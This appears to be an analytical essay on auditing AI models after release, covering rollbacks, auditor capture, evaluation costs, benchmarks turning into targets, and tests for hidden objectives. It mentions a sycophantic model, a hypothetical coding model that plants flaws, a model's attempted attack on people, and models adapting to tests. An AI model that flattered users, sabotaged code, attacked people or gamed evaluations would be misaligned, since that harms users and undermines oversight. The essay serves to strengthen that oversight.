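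Current practice falls well short of this. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a March 2026 report from NIST, the US standards institute, which found that testing before release has become more sophisticated but monitoring after release remains underdeveloped. Medicine has a longer history of regulation but also has gaps. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration contained a forward-looking study of the device's performance on the market.

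A provider needs to plan in advance how it will act on bad news. Konrad and colleagues would require providers to specify which incidents or failure rates trigger a restriction, name the person who decides, and record how long the decision takes. A developer can withdraw an update, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it rolled back a version of GPT-4o that had become sycophantic (too eager to please its users).

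A rollback can come too late. If the coding model does a million jobs a day and plants a flaw in 1 in 10,000, it plants 100 flaws a day. If a customer first discovers one after 30 days, about 3,000 are already in use, and withdrawing the model removes none of them. The provider can warn its customers, who can search for the flaws and repair them, but nobody can recover data that a thief has already copied through one.

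For the gravest harms, the first clear failure may be the catastrophe that the rules were meant to prevent, so regulators have to rely on lesser incidents as warnings. Mythos 5's attempted attack on real people was one such warning, and it led AISI to test eight models for the same behaviour. A quiet period is much weaker evidence. A few weeks without an incident are some evidence that a model does not often do serious harm, but almost no evidence that it would not do so once in several years.

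### What these remedies cost

Evaluators who see the probabilities of a model's outputs can sometimes work out details of its design, as Charnock and colleagues note. To test for dangerous capabilities, they may also need a version of the model without its usual refusals, and that version would be valuable to a criminal. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the methods for finding the part of a model responsible for refusal could help someone disable it. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as secure rooms on the company's premises and separate teams that each see only part of the material. These precautions protect the company, but the public has to take more on trust as auditors keep more confidential.

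An auditor who depends on a client may become reluctant to displease it, a problem known as capture. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says that under the bill, an auditor's payment could not depend on the result and neither side could have any other financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor every year, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that at AAL-3, someone other than the developer pay the auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that audits the auditors.

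The largest AI companies can afford to spend a few million dollars a year on testing, though perhaps a small provider that adapts somebody else's model cannot. Good tests also become more expensive to write as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that only the hardest questions still distinguish the leading models, and that few experts can write them. They also expect companies to spend too little on tests that mostly benefit others. If a test producer receives a fifth of the benefit, it will stop spending when an extra dollar earns it only a dollar, even though that dollar would still bring society five.

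*Tests becoming targets.* Once developers know how regulators will judge a model, they have a reason to improve its score whether or not the model becomes safer. Esposito and Zhang represent a question's power to distinguish between models as

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when the two match. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far developers or their models have already adapted to the question. A well-matched question with z at 0.6 has lost 60% of its power. The formula is an assumption about how tests wear out, not a measured law. It also concerns ranking, and a safety test that every model passes can still support a bound on how often they fail.

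*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* makes a stronger claim, that models adapt to a test while taking it. But a test normally changes a model's weights only if a developer trains the model on the test or its results, so auditors can limit this by keeping their questions private.

Private questions make a result harder to reproduce, and reproducibility was one of the reasons for wider access. Esposito and Zhang propose publishing the procedure and protecting the questions, since critics can judge a method without seeing every item. Outsiders can check results from protected questions through confidential panels or attested evaluation. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* adds a sunset clause, under which a test expires unless somebody shows that it still measures what it should. That would have been useful for SWE-bench Verified, which companies kept citing after models had seen some of its problems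 in training.

### What would change Seth and Sankarapu's view

Seth and Sankarapu name three findings, any of which would lead them to revise their position substantially if it held over the next two to three years:

1. Existing evaluators routinely catch hidden-objective failures before release without evidence from inside the model.
2. Pilots show that probes, patching and training comparisons distinguish aligned models from cleverly misaligned ones no better than well-designed behavioural tests do.
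3. Oversight bodies routinely accept evidence of a sound process as enough to substantiate claims that catastrophic risk is absent.

Researchers would again have to plant hidden objectives to measure how routinely evaluators catch them. If evaluators caught all 50 of 50 planted objectives, researchers could be 95% confident that the true catch rate for objectives of that kind was above 94%. Seth and Sankarapu would still have to say what rate they regard as routine and whether success with planted objectives is enough.

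The comparison between internal and behavioural methods is the easiest of the three to measure, since researchers can try both on the same models. But Seth and Sankarapu's pilot would not provide this comparison, because it is designed for claims such as reliable refusal. They would need to add models with known hidden objectives and define what counts as a "well-designed" behavioural test before seeing the results.

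Official acceptance is the easiest to count and the least informative, since it shows only that a filing was legally sufficient. It would be relevant to the dispute only if the regulator's decisions later proved accurate, which could take decades to establish for rare catastrophes.

Seth and Sankarapu write that any one of these findings would imply that the audit gap is transient, but a failure of the internal methods would not imply this. If probes and patching prove no better than behavioural tests, and behavioural tests still miss hidden objectives, the gap will be harder to close than Seth and Sankarapu hoped.
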